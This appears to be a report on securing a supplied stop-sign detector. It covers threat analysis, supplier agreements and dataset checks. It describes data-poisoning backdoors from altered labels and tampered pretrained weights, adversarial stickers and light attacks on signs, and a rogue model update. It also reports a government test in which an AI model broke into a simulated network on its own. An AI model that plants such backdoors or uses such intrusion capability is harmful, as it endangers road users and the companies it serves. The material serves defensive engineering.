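Teams often look for threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Altering labels is a kind of tampering, but a bribed annotator has permission to write labels, so access controls will not stop the change and the file will look intact. The checklist fits a sticker on a real stop sign even less well, because the attack exploits how the model responds to a correctly recorded image and alters nothing that belongs to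 the OEM.

**A backdoor cannot be patched like a bug in the navigation unit's Bluetooth code.** It has no faulty lines to correct, so the Tier-1 has to find the bad images, remove them, and then retrain and retest the whole model. If the Tier-1 cannot find the images, it may have to discard the whole batch from the labelling firm. A treatment plan of "patch when discovered" therefore leaves out most of this work, as well as the time the cars will spend on the road with the old model.

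**Altered labels can take months to have an effect.** The five feasibility factors suit an attack that happens in one stretch. Here, the attacker alters labels at the labelling firm in spring, the Tier-1 trains the model in summer, and the sticker appears on a sign the following year. By then the attacker no longer has access, so a team updating its TARA may lower the rating for the labelling firm even though the altered labels are still in the dataset. Better checks on annotators protect only future batches. For existing batches, the Tier-1 needs the original images, the labels and a record of who entered them.

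**An accident can look like an attack.** An attack path consists of deliberate actions, so a tired annotator's mistake does not have one, and it makes no sense to rate the expertise it took. The safety team analyses such mistakes separately. Czekster mentions methods that try to combine the two analyses, including SAHARA from 2015, which adds STRIDE to the safety engineers' hazard analysis. More simply, both teams can work from one list of damage scenarios. "The car drives through a junction without stopping" belongs on that list whatever the cause, and some safeguards work for every cause. For example, a car that compares the signs it detects with a digital map may notice that it missed a stop sign, whether the label was wrong by accident or on purpose.

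### The European map of attack scenarios from 2021

A team that starts with an empty list of threats can borrow from earlier ones. Dede and colleagues worked out five hypothetical attacks on AI in vehicles for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its Joint Research Centre. For each they give the attacker's steps, the assets affected and possible countermeasures, with these ratings:

| Scenario | Impact | Ease of detection | Spread to other cars |
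|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, paint or projected light on signs and road markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| An intruder in the car's network alters the data that the planning model receives | High | Difficult | High |
| Fake signs enter the training data through reports from cars | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| A rogue model comes from the OEM's servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
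| Jamming or forging of sensor, radio and satellite signals | High to crucial | Medium | High |

The last column shows how many cars an attack can reach, which the standard's example matrix leaves out. In that matrix, a severe injury gets the same rating whether the attack can reach one car or a million. A doctored sign affects only the cars that pass it, but an altered detector goes into every car of the type, so an OEM would benefit from recording the number of cars next to the risk value.

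Dede and colleagues also attacked a sign detector they had trained on German road images. Tiny changes to the pixels made it report more than 100 signs in a scene with two. An attacker would need access to the car's computer to do this. In a second attack, a sticker-like patch on a "keep right" sign made the detector read "priority road". They also describe tests on commercial systems. In one, a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made a Tesla read 85 mph. In another, researchers fooled a Mobileye system with a sign projected from a drone.

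The list has gaps for anyone buying a model, because none of the five scenarios starts at a labelling firm or with a tampered pretrained model. The report does, however, recommend security policies for third-party providers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) offers a more complete scheme, which sorts attacks on vehicle vision by whether they enter through the data, the model or the input. It describes eight kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and interference with a model's logic.

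Their survey also includes attacks on signs that a passer-by could hardly notice. GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs to create stripes that are invisible to the human eye but appear in the camera's picture, because the camera records an image line by line. Another attack uses reflective patches that disturb sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night. Rating detection as "easy" is too optimistic for attacks like these.

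In 2021 Dede and colleagues wrote that the evidence consisted of theory and of experiments in laboratories and controlled settings. The newer attacks on road signs have also come from researchers. They show what is possible, which is enough to put a threat on the list, but not how often anybody tries it. The law has changed more since 2021. The report suggested that companies could consider complying with Regulation 155, and OEMs in the EU now have to comply.

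### What counts of reported flaws can add

Records of security flaws in real products give a team some idea of where attackers might get in. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 automotive software vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, covering January 2022 to September 2024. *Software Quality Journal* published their study in September 2026.

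*Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that the largest group of flaws, about 150 or 36.2%, was in external applications, the apps and online services connected to cars. Another 23.5% were in chip systems and embedded software, and 14.8% were in telematics, the software that records and transmits data about the car. Most flaws arose during coding or, less often, design. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that about 45% were rated high severity, and that the share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade.

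This is a reason to trace the attack path for a false update to the stop-sign detector back beyond the update servers, since it may start in a customer app or a web service that shares a login system with them. Basu recommends separating driving systems from entertainment and connected services, so that an intruder in one cannot move straight into the other.

The study counts reported flaws, not attacks. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Basu also told Öz that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls. The count depends on what researchers look for and what companies disclose, so apps' growing share of the flaws may partly reflect more people testing apps. The count does not measure an attacker's odds of success, so a team should not use 36.2% as a feasibility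 rating.

The research group also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers include in their own. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes similar scans of self-driving software. Such scans can find a weakness in the program that loads the detector's weights, but they do not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Public vulnerability databases also would not normally list wrong labels in a supplier's private dataset. A clean scan is therefore no reason to lower the ratings for the labelling firm or the pretrained model.

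### Feasibility when expertise is cheap

A feasibility rating depends partly on how many people could carry out the attack. The false update is rated "very low" partly because it takes several experts months of work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published a test on 1 December 2026 that casts doubt on that reasoning.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. Its designers had analysed the threats to it, reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

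Some of the test conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model this way. An OEM with staff watching its servers around the clock might have caught the intruder. But many real networks have not had a security review as careful as Zero Energy's, and a labelling firm's network is unlikely to be among the best protected.

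Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of a closely related model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. Its predecessor had solved 14%, 17% and none. Some attacks therefore still need rare human skill, but a team can no longer assume this of every attack that once needed an expert.

The ratings also age quickly, while a Regulation 155 certificate can last three years. The AI Security Institute had earlier built an easier network that it estimated would take people 20 hours to get through. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is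 speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have already exceeded the estimate.

Cheap expertise does not raise all three ratings equally:

- **False update:** The attacker no longer needs a team of experts to get into the servers, and "very low" becomes hard to defend. The separate key and the two employees still stand in the way, so "low" and a risk of 3 seem reasonable. If the server can sign files without human approval, the rating should go to high and the risk to 5.
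- **Altered labels:** An AI model could help to steal an annotator's login, but bribing an annotator never took much technical skill. The rating stays at medium unless the labelling firm's logins are its main protection.
- **Tampered pretrained model:** It has become easier to break into the seller's file store. Breaking into networks is a different skill from building a backdoor that survives retraining, however, and the network test did not measure the latter. A cautious team would record both low and medium, with the reason for each.

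These ratings take little account of motive. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. Someone who had no reason to make cars run stop signs before probably has none now. That may keep the number of attacks down, but an OEM has little control over motives. After the December test, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes progress in AI as changing the risk calculation for all organisations.

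An OEM can check its existing TARA for this problem without redoing it. For each attack path, the team sets expertise to the easiest level, shortens the time accordingly and looks up the risk again. If the risk rises, the old rating depended on skilled attackers being scarce. The team can then add a safeguard that an attacker cannot overcome by skill alone, such as a second person's approval or a key that never leaves its hardware. It should also record the rating's date and the kind of attacker it assumed, so that the next reviewer can tell whether the assumption still holds.

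## Dividing the work between OEM, supplier and cloud provider

Having a second firm label every stop sign reduces the risk from a bribed annotator only if somebody pays for it and examines the disagreements. The OEM may assume the Tier-1 does this, while the Tier-1 assumes the labelling firm does. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require customers and suppliers to settle who does what in an interface agreement, a contract document listing each company's tasks and the evidence it hands over. The Vehicle Certification Agency refers OEMs to clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 for help with this.

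### Choosing a supplier and asking for a price

The self-driving company Motional publishes its security procedures, called AVCDL, for others to use. According to AVCDL's *Supply Chain Material*, the customer first sends a request for information, and the supplier describes its security processes and rates their maturity. The two companies then agree on their responsibilities during the request for quotation, before development starts.

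Part 8 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires the customer to evaluate whether the supplier can develop something of comparable complexity and safety level. The levels run from A to D, with D demanding the most risk reduction. Evidence can include the supplier's quality management, past performance and the results of earlier safety assessments. For security, the supplier provides a "record of capability". *Supply Chain Strategies*, by the vehicle-security company Upstream, says this record contains evidence of security management for vehicles, general information security and past assessments.

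A Tier-1 supplier with an excellent record in brake controllers may never have trained a model. The OEM should therefore ask for an example of a machine-learning component the supplier has already delivered, preferably one it later had to correct and retrain.

Wilson (2022), a security engineer at Motional, acknowledges in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* that security is rarely the main reason for choosing a supplier. Customers choose a supplier for what its product can do, and sometimes find that it lacks the expertise for the security work. Wilson suggests that the customer can then give guidance, recommend an outside specialist or pay for the missing work. A Tier-1 has the same options if its labelling firm draws bounding boxes well but has never recorded who changed a label.

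Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 requires the request for quotation to include the security tasks the supplier should take on, the relevant security goals or requirements, and a request that the supplier follow the standard. Suppliers base their price on this document, so if the OEM wants the Tier-1 to store the training images for 15 years, saying so here is cheaper than raising it after the contract is signed.

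### What the two kinds of agreement contain

A security interface agreement lists each company's contacts, tasks and deadlines, the documents the companies will exchange, and the period it covers. It also records which of the standard's activities they have agreed to omit or do differently. Wilson advises leaving time for both legal departments, because the agreement is binding.

*Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from VDA, the German association of carmakers and suppliers, includes a template agreement with a row for each document or other result that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. Letters in each row show which company is responsible for the result, approves it, supports the work or only receives information. For example, the supplier writes the component's security specification and shares it for both companies to approve. The OEM validates the security goals and may run its own penetration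 test (a simulated attack).

VDA makes the OEM responsible for the threat analysis (TARA), while the supplier does a generic analysis of its component and uses it to check the OEM's goals. But Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, still list who performs the TARA as an open problem in the industry. They also report that customers and suppliers usually share the bare minimum, and they know of no common format for exchanging TARA results. Their evidence comes from their own project work and conversations with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies, so it shows a recurring problem but not how common it is. They recommend that the agreement state which information the companies will share and which method they will use to rate threats. Naming the method would prevent the confusion over the false update, whose risk is 2 by one method and 5 by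 another.

ISO 26262 has a separate development interface agreement for safety. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford used it in pilot projects that included driver assistance. For every document, the agreement records who writes it, when it is due, whether the OEM gets a copy or may only read it at the supplier's premises, and whether the OEM will spot-check, fully review or approve it. Frese and colleagues recommend listing even the documents that the companies will not exchange, so that the OEM at least knows they exist.

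These rules apply to subcontractors at every level of the supply chain, and a carmaker that trains its own models can treat its departments as suppliers. But ISO 26262 exempts purchases that give the supplier no responsibility for safety. A Tier-1 could treat labelling as exempt because it is only buying hours of annotation. The annotators would then have no agreed safety duties, even though their labels influence when the car brakes. The OEM can prevent this by requiring the Tier-1 to sign an interface agreement with the labelling firm.

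### Components developed for an unknown car

A Tier-1 often develops a component before it has a customer, so it has to guess how customers will use it. Both standards call such a component "out of context". The *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2025), from Taiwan's vehicle manufacturers' association (TTVMA), gives a microcontroller as an example. It distinguishes out-of-context components from off-the-shelf ones such as open-source libraries, whose developers may not know about ISO/SAE 21434.

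The supplier writes down its assumptions, and the OEM has to check them against the real car. If one is wrong, somebody has to change either the component or the car. The checks for the stop-sign detector might turn out like this:

| Tier-1's assumption | What the OEM finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.3 metres above the road | In the van version it is at 2.1 metres | The Tier-1 tests with images from that height and retrains if necessary |
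| Stop signs are octagonal | The OEM also wants to sell the car in Japan, where they are triangular | The Tier-1 needs new images, labels and tests |
| A digital map provides a second source for stop signs | The cheapest version has no map | The OEM adds one or reassesses the danger of a missed sign |
| The car accepts only signed model files | This is true of every version | The OEM files the evidence |

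A learned component can also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. If every training image came through a clean windscreen, the detector may depend on clean glass without the Tier-1 knowing it. The OEM therefore needs a description of the dataset as well as the list of assumptions, so that its engineers can look for differences between the data and the car. It needs the same description for the data behind the pretrained weights, which came from a truck with a much higher camera.

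### What a learned component adds to the agreement

VDA's model agreement covers development tools, incident plans and the end of support, but has no row for datasets, labels, weights or retraining. An OEM could add clauses like these, with periods that are only starting points for negotiation:

| Subject | Possible clause for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Data origin and rights | The Tier-1 names the source of every batch of images and of the pretrained weights, and confirms that it may use them for training until support ends |
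| Access to weights and test data | The OEM may run the model on its own images and inspect samples of the training and test data. An escrow company holds the original weights |
| Notice of retraining | The Tier-1 gives 30 days' notice of any new version and says what changed in the data, labels or training program |
| Reporting of flaws | The Tier-1 reports suspected tampering within 24 hours and other errors affecting stop signs within five working days, even if it does not yet know the cause |
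| Signing a release | The Tier-1 signs the model file to prove its origin. Two named OEM employees must approve it before the OEM signs it for the cars |
| Retraining after the contract ends | Until support ends, the Tier-1 retrains at an agreed price or hands over everything a successor needs |

An escrow company is a neutral third party that holds material and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. With only the weights, the OEM could keep using the detector and perhaps adjust it with new images. A successor would also need the dataset and the training program to reliably remove the effect of bad labels.

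Rights to the data can expire while the cars are still in use. If the Tier-1 licensed its winter recordings for five years, the detector trained on them stays in the cars after the licence ends, but the Tier-1 may no longer be allowed to train a replacement on those recordings. The OEM should check for expiry dates when it reads the list of sources, because renewing a licence later could be expensive or impossible.

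The notice period must cover even small changes, since correcting the speed-limit labels can alter how well the detector recognises stop signs. Suppliers may object that 30 days is too long when a flaw is dangerous, so the agreement can allow faster delivery in those cases, as long as the OEM still tests the new model before signing it.

### The tasks a cloud provider leaves to its customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the companies that store Mobileye's footage, publishes a shared-responsibility model. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, hardware, network and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", and the work involved depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, maintain the programs on it and configure the firewall. With a storage service,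 AWS maintains the operating system, but the customer still decides who has access and how to encrypt the data.

For a Tier-1 that trains the detector on rented virtual machines, the division looks like this:

| Task | Who does it | What can happen if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the data centre and maintain its hardware | Cloud provider | Somebody steals or destroys disks with training data |
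| Keep customers' machines separate | Cloud provider | Another customer reads the weights |
| Update the operating system | Tier-1 | An intruder gets in through a known flaw |
| Choose and update the training software | Tier-1 | A tampered library alters the weights |
| Decide who may change labels or copy weights | Tier-1 | A former annotator's login still works |
| Switch on the access logs and read them | Tier-1 | Nobody can find out who changed a label |
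| Check that the labels are correct | Tier-1 | The provider stores wrong labels as reliably as right ones |

A managed training service would take over the operating system and some of the software, but the last three tasks would stay with the Tier-1 supplier.

Large cloud providers give customers reports by outside auditors. These reports are good evidence for the first two rows but don't cover the others. An OEM that accepts them as proof of secure training has not checked the part that the Tier-1 controls.

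The cloud provider will probably not sign an automotive interface agreement, because it sells to most customers on standard terms. The Tier-1 supplier has to compare those terms with the OEM's requirements and do any work the terms leave out. For the same reason, the OEM should ask in which region the provider stores the data, how long it keeps logs and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a type of machine.

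Many buyers of AI know little about the companies behind it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The accompanying survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations in several industries, so the figure is weak evidence about carmakers.

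### A responsibility matrix for the stop-sign detector

Oka and Vinzenz (2026), in *Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain*, argue that the old hierarchy of OEM, Tier-1 and Tier-2 is breaking down and that no company can handle the new security problems alone. They propose joint responsibility that includes technology and service providers. Cooperation helps companies find problems, but when two companies are responsible for the same task, each can wait for the other to do it. Wilson expects most tasks to have one responsible company. Two companies share responsibility only where each has its own part to do, such as training its own staff.

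The matrix below follows that principle. It is a first draft for the four imaginary companies.

| Task | Who does it | Who approves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats to the whole function | OEM | OEM reviewer outside the project | TARA with its assumptions, including the Tier-1's analysis of the detector |
| Write the labelling rules | Tier-1 | OEM | Dated rules, with annotators' questions and the answers |
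| Collect images and confirm the rights to them | Tier-1 | OEM | List of sources, dates, places and permitted uses |
| Label the signs | Labelling firm | Tier-1 | Labels with the annotator's identity and the time of each change |
| Examine disagreements with the second labelling | Tier-1 | OEM, by sampling | List of disagreements and decisions |
| Check the pretrained weights | Tier-1 | OEM | Seller, version, file fingerprint and test results |
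| Protect the data centre | Cloud provider | Tier-1 | Outside auditor's report |
| Control access to data and weights | Tier-1 | Tier-1 security manager outside the project | Access list, logs and a quarterly review |
| Train and select the model | Tier-1 | Tier-1 reviewer outside the project | Training record and comparison of candidates |
| Test the model before acceptance | OEM | OEM safety and security managers | Results on images the Tier-1 has never seen |
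| Sign the release for the cars | OEM | Two named OEM employees | Signed file and approval record |
| Report data flaws to the OEM | Tier-1 | OEM | Dated notice with the affected batches and model versions |
| Retrain after a flaw | Tier-1 | OEM | New training record and test results |

A file fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the number changes, so the OEM can confirm that it received the model the Tier-1 tested.

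An OEM's approval of a row adds no assurance if the OEM lacks the time or skill to check the evidence. In this draft, the OEM reads the labelling rules in full, because they are short and an error in them affects every image, but it checks only samples of the disagreements. The Tier-1 has to copy the rows for the labelling firm and the cloud provider into its own contracts with them.

### A labelling flaw found five years after sale

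Suppose the labelling firm's contract with the Tier-1 ends before the first cars go on sale. Five years after sales begin, while working for another customer, the firm discovers that its old software suggested "yield" for stop signs half hidden by branches, and that tired annotators often accepted the suggestion.

The draft matrix fails because it requires the Tier-1 to report flaws to the OEM but doesn't require anyone to report them to the Tier-1. The labelling firm has a reason not to report them, because the Tier-1 might demand compensation.

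If the firm does report the flaw, the Tier-1 has to find out which models were trained on the affected batches and then decide whether its contract covers the problem. A clause on "cybersecurity support" may not apply because there was no attack, and a clause on product defects may have expired. An agreement that covers any data flaw affecting safety, whatever the cause, avoids this dispute.

Next, the Tier-1 supplier needs the images, the labels and a working copy of its training environment. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to keep the configuration information they need for repairs, such as software versions, until security support ends. According to TTVMA, the standard only recommends keeping the test and build environment reproducible. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and still be unable to run its old training program if the cloud provider no longer rents out the type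 of machine it ran on.

The length of support is also open to negotiation. *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)*, a November 2025 position paper by the VDA, notes that neither UN Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 sets minimum terms for agreements between OEMs and suppliers covering the years after production. Under the regulation, the OEM is expected to manage security until the last car of the type is gone. The VDA calls this impossible in practice, even with contracts, because toolmakers and suppliers of standard software support their products only for a limited time. It wants manufacturers to be able to set an end date for each part of the car, after which they would only monitor passively.

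The VDA represents companies that would save money under this proposal, but its point about tools is sound and gives the OEM a reason to settle the details while the supplier still wants the contract. The VDA puts parts that directly affect safety in the category that most needs protection, but would let manufacturers choose the minimum period. Five years is early in the life of most cars, and an OEM would find it hard to justify agreeing to less for a detector connected to the brakes.

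The OEM can close the gap by adding three rows:

| Task | Who does it | Who approves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors discovered in old labels, until support ends | Labelling firm | Tier-1 | Dated notice and list of batches |
| Keep the data and training environment usable, until support ends | Tier-1 | OEM | Yearly retraining of the released model, with similar test results |
| Hold a copy for a successor | Escrow company | OEM | Yearly check that the copy is complete |

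The yearly retraining is a practice run. Training usually involves some randomness, so the retrained model will rarely have exactly the same weights, and the Tier-1 compares the test results instead. The exercise takes computing time and an engineer's attention, but it reveals missing files while somebody may still remember where they were.

The agreement should also specify who pays. The labelling firm could be liable for careless work, but a small firm may not have the money to retrain a detector, let alone update a million cars. If the companies agree on a price in advance, the work can start before they have settled who was at fault.

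### Training platforms and the next edition of ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, including their components and interfaces, so it does not cover a rented training cluster. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the working group that maintains the standard, says in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the next edition will not change this.

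The group decided in November 2025 to keep the scope and structure. The new edition will leave out external systems, but will explain how they relate to the vehicle and refer to standards that cover them. It will also give more guidance on out-of-context components and on doing a TARA from a supplier's viewpoint. Work was due to start in 2026 and take more than three years, so the new edition is unlikely to appear before 2029.

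The roadmap does not define "external systems", but a training platform is almost certainly one of them. The platform's security would then depend on general information security standards, such as ISO 27001. These help keep intruders away from the data, but somebody still has to connect them to the vehicle's risks, because an auditor of the Tier-1's computer systems will not normally ask whether a changed label could make a car miss a stop sign.

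The current edition offers one way to include the platform. It requires companies to manage any tool that could affect a component's security, and suggests access control and protection against unintended use, among other measures. Its examples of tools include development and checking software. A training program determines the detector's weights, so it makes sense to treat that program, and the cluster it runs on, as tools. A Tier-1 could dispute this because the standard does not mention training platforms. The OEM can avoid the dispute by stating in the interface agreement that the platform counts as a tool.

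One SAE task force is working on how companies exchange TARA information, and another is working on bills of materials for the supply chain. Krzeszewski says their results may go into the new edition. Until then, OEMs and Tier-1 suppliers have to agree on formats between themselves.

### Cybersecurity assurance levels

An interface agreement can require the Tier-1 to test the detector's security without stating how thoroughly. Cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which appear in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434, are meant to define how thorough such testing must be. The working group is developing them further in a separate specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475.

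In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), the OEM assigns a cybersecurity assurance level to each security goal, based on how severe the damage could be and how close an attacker has to get. The requirements derived from that goal inherit its level, and so do the parts of the vehicle that must meet them. A part with several requirements takes the highest level among them. Even at the lowest level, the company has to meet all the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434.

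The draft has three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. According to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), higher levels can change which activities a company performs, how deeply and formally it performs them, and how independent the people involved are. Wooderson proposes requiring no independent assessment at the basic level. At the intermediate level, the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the team. At the advanced level, the assessor must come from outside the department, which must not control the assessor's management, resources or release authority.

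The level depends on damage and distance, so it does not fall when an attack needs rare expertise. If AI made attackers more skilled, the stop-sign detector would keep its level, but its feasibility ratings would have to change. Only parts of the vehicle inherit the level, so labels do not. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for OEMs, Tier-1s and suppliers of software, hardware and chip designs, but none for data or training. An OEM that wants the labelling firm to work to the detector's level has to tell the firm so and explain what the level requires for labels, such as an independent second labelling of every stop sign.

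PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once the safeguards are in place. The OEM rates the feasibility of altering labels as "medium". It could require the Tier-1 to reduce this to "low" and let the Tier-1 choose the safeguards. This part is informative, so the specification does not require anyone to use it.

A contract that demands "CAL 3" should name the document and version, because the annex to ISO/SAE 21434 has four levels and the draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 has three. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date for PAS 8475. *Road vehicles* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a draft with an edition date of July 2026.

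### How much the supplier has to show

The Tier-1 has good reasons to protect its records. Its dataset may be the most valuable thing it owns, and some of its customers are learning to build detectors themselves. But the OEM needs evidence for the authority and the courts.

The OEM usually keeps a summary and can read the complete document at the supplier's premises, a compromise VDA describes as "short as deliverable and full at location". In VDA's model, the supplier hands over only the interface agreement and the security specification in full. Frese and colleagues say assessors should look at technical documents, since process descriptions and presentations do not show how engineers applied the process. They trace each of the OEM's safety requirements to the supplier's version of it, then spot-check the more detailed work below that.

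This works well for documents that an engineer can read in a day, but badly for 52,000 images and a file of weights, which nobody can assess by reading. The Tier-1 should therefore give the OEM's visiting engineers a computer with the dataset and the model. The engineers could draw their own random sample of labels, look up who changed them and run their own images through the detector, then leave with the results but no copies of the dataset or model. They should choose the sample during the visit so that the Tier-1 cannot prepare it.

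An independent laboratory could examine the material for several OEMs at once, as laboratories already do for smartcards. According to Wooderson, this makes results comparable and spreads the cost, but it is slow and expensive, and access to the supplier's intellectual property has to be controlled. A laboratory would be well suited to examining the Tier-1's access controls and record-keeping, because these are much the same for every customer. Each OEM would still have to test the detector in its own car.

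Most OEMs can do without a readable copy of the weights, but they must be able to test the model, sample its data and confirm that the tested file is the one in the car. If a Tier-1 refuses all three, the OEM cannot verify the supplier's safeguards and should calculate the risk as if they did not exist. For altered labels, this raises the risk from 3 to 4. The OEM should then decide whether to buy before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

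## Sourcing and checking the training data

An interface agreement can require the Tier-1 to name the source of every image, but somebody still has to know what tends to go wrong with images from that source. The Tier-1 in the example combines recordings from its own test cars, datasets it has bought or downloaded, and synthetic images. It then sends the real images to the labelling firm.

### Where the images and labels come from

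A supplier has the most control when it records with a test fleet, because it chooses the cars, cameras and routes. But one interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets show sunny weather, so models struggle in rain or at night. Sensors can also drift out of sync, so a box derived from the laser scanner lands beside the sign in the camera image. To tamper with the recordings, an attacker needs access to the files, or enough knowledge of the route to put stickers on signs before the cars film them. Stickers alone would do little harm, because annotators would still label the signs correctly and the detector would learn to ignore the stickers. Recordings from customers' cars carry similar risks, and the supplier has less control over what those cars film.

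A supplier that buys a dataset also accepts someone else's decisions about what to film and how to classify it. A head of research at a Tier-1 supplier told Saeeda and colleagues about a class list from the United States that did not include trams. The buyer normally receives finished files and cannot see whether anyone altered them before the sale. A checksum does not reveal such changes because it only compares the data with what the source published, as the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, notes in its guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025).

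Researchers have found many mistakes in public datasets. KITTI, a collection of German road scenes, is one of the most popular. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators label it again and counted 63,348 objects instead of 39,597. Many of the extra objects are small or half hidden, and some are in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately left out. Among larger objects on which the annotators largely agreed, the number missing was still equal to 2.4% of the original labels. Another 5.5% had badly placed boxes and 1.2% had the wrong class. KITTI's classes are vehicles and people, so these rates may not apply to road signs. An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a public dataset, which is a reason to download it from the original publisher.

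A simulation program records where it places each sign, so no annotator can mislabel it. However, the simulated picture may differ from what a real camera would record. In Hawkins's method, developers add fog with a simple mathematical model, use generative AI for rain and glare, and then check random samples of the AI's pictures. Without that check, the detector might learn to recognise artificial raindrops. Tampering can also spread further in simulated data than in real recordings, because one altered sign in the simulator's library appears in every scene that uses it.

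Labelling introduces errors into all the real images. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of instructions. A researcher described annotators who trusted automatic suggestions too much, and said that checking everything by hand costs more than companies can afford. Penquitt and colleagues measured this trust by showing a suggested class to some annotators but not to others. Annotators tended to confirm the suggestion on two datasets, but the effect was weak or absent on KITTI. The effect is probably stronger when an object is hard to identify, such as a stop sign half covered by branches.

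### The data lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the document usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, requires developers to define a lifecycle for the datasets they use. For the stop-sign detector it looks like this:

| Step | What the Tier-1 does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Works out what the images and labels must contain for the detector to be safe |
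| Design | Decides what to film, buy or generate, and how to separate training data from test data |
| Implementation | Collects the images, generates missing ones and has the signs labelled |
| Verification | Checks the dataset against the written requirements |
| Validation | Checks whether a dataset that meets the requirements is good enough for the detector's real use |
| Maintenance | Corrects errors, adds new images and records each version |

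*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that vehicle safety requirements shape the requirements for the AI system, from which developers derive those for the dataset. For example, if the car must stop at stop signs in the rain, the detector must recognise them in the rain, and the dataset must contain enough examples of wet stop signs. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to keep the links between dataset and AI safety requirements traceable.

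Hawkins's example has five dataset requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs used on British roads. Each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part. Every class must have the same number of examples, and the dataset must include every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, or more than 74,000 across 43 classes of sign, while the dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, but a supplier that claims full coverage should be able to show how many images of stop signs it has for each combination that can. In Hawkins's example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

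*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains the clause from the viewpoint of engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm. It lists nine properties for developers to consider, including completeness, traceability and independence. Independence means that no information leaks from the training data into the test data. If neighbouring frames from one video end up in both, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. The paper cites work on two public mapping datasets in which the same places appeared in training and testing. Results dropped significantly once the researchers separated the places. The Tier-1 should therefore divide its images by location, because the same stop sign looks much the same on different days.

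Dataset safety analysis accompanies the first three steps. Its purpose is to find gaps and errors in the data that could make the detector unsafe, and Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining four established methods:

- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP):** The team applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. This might turn up no stop signs at night, less rain than planned or wrong labels on half-hidden signs.
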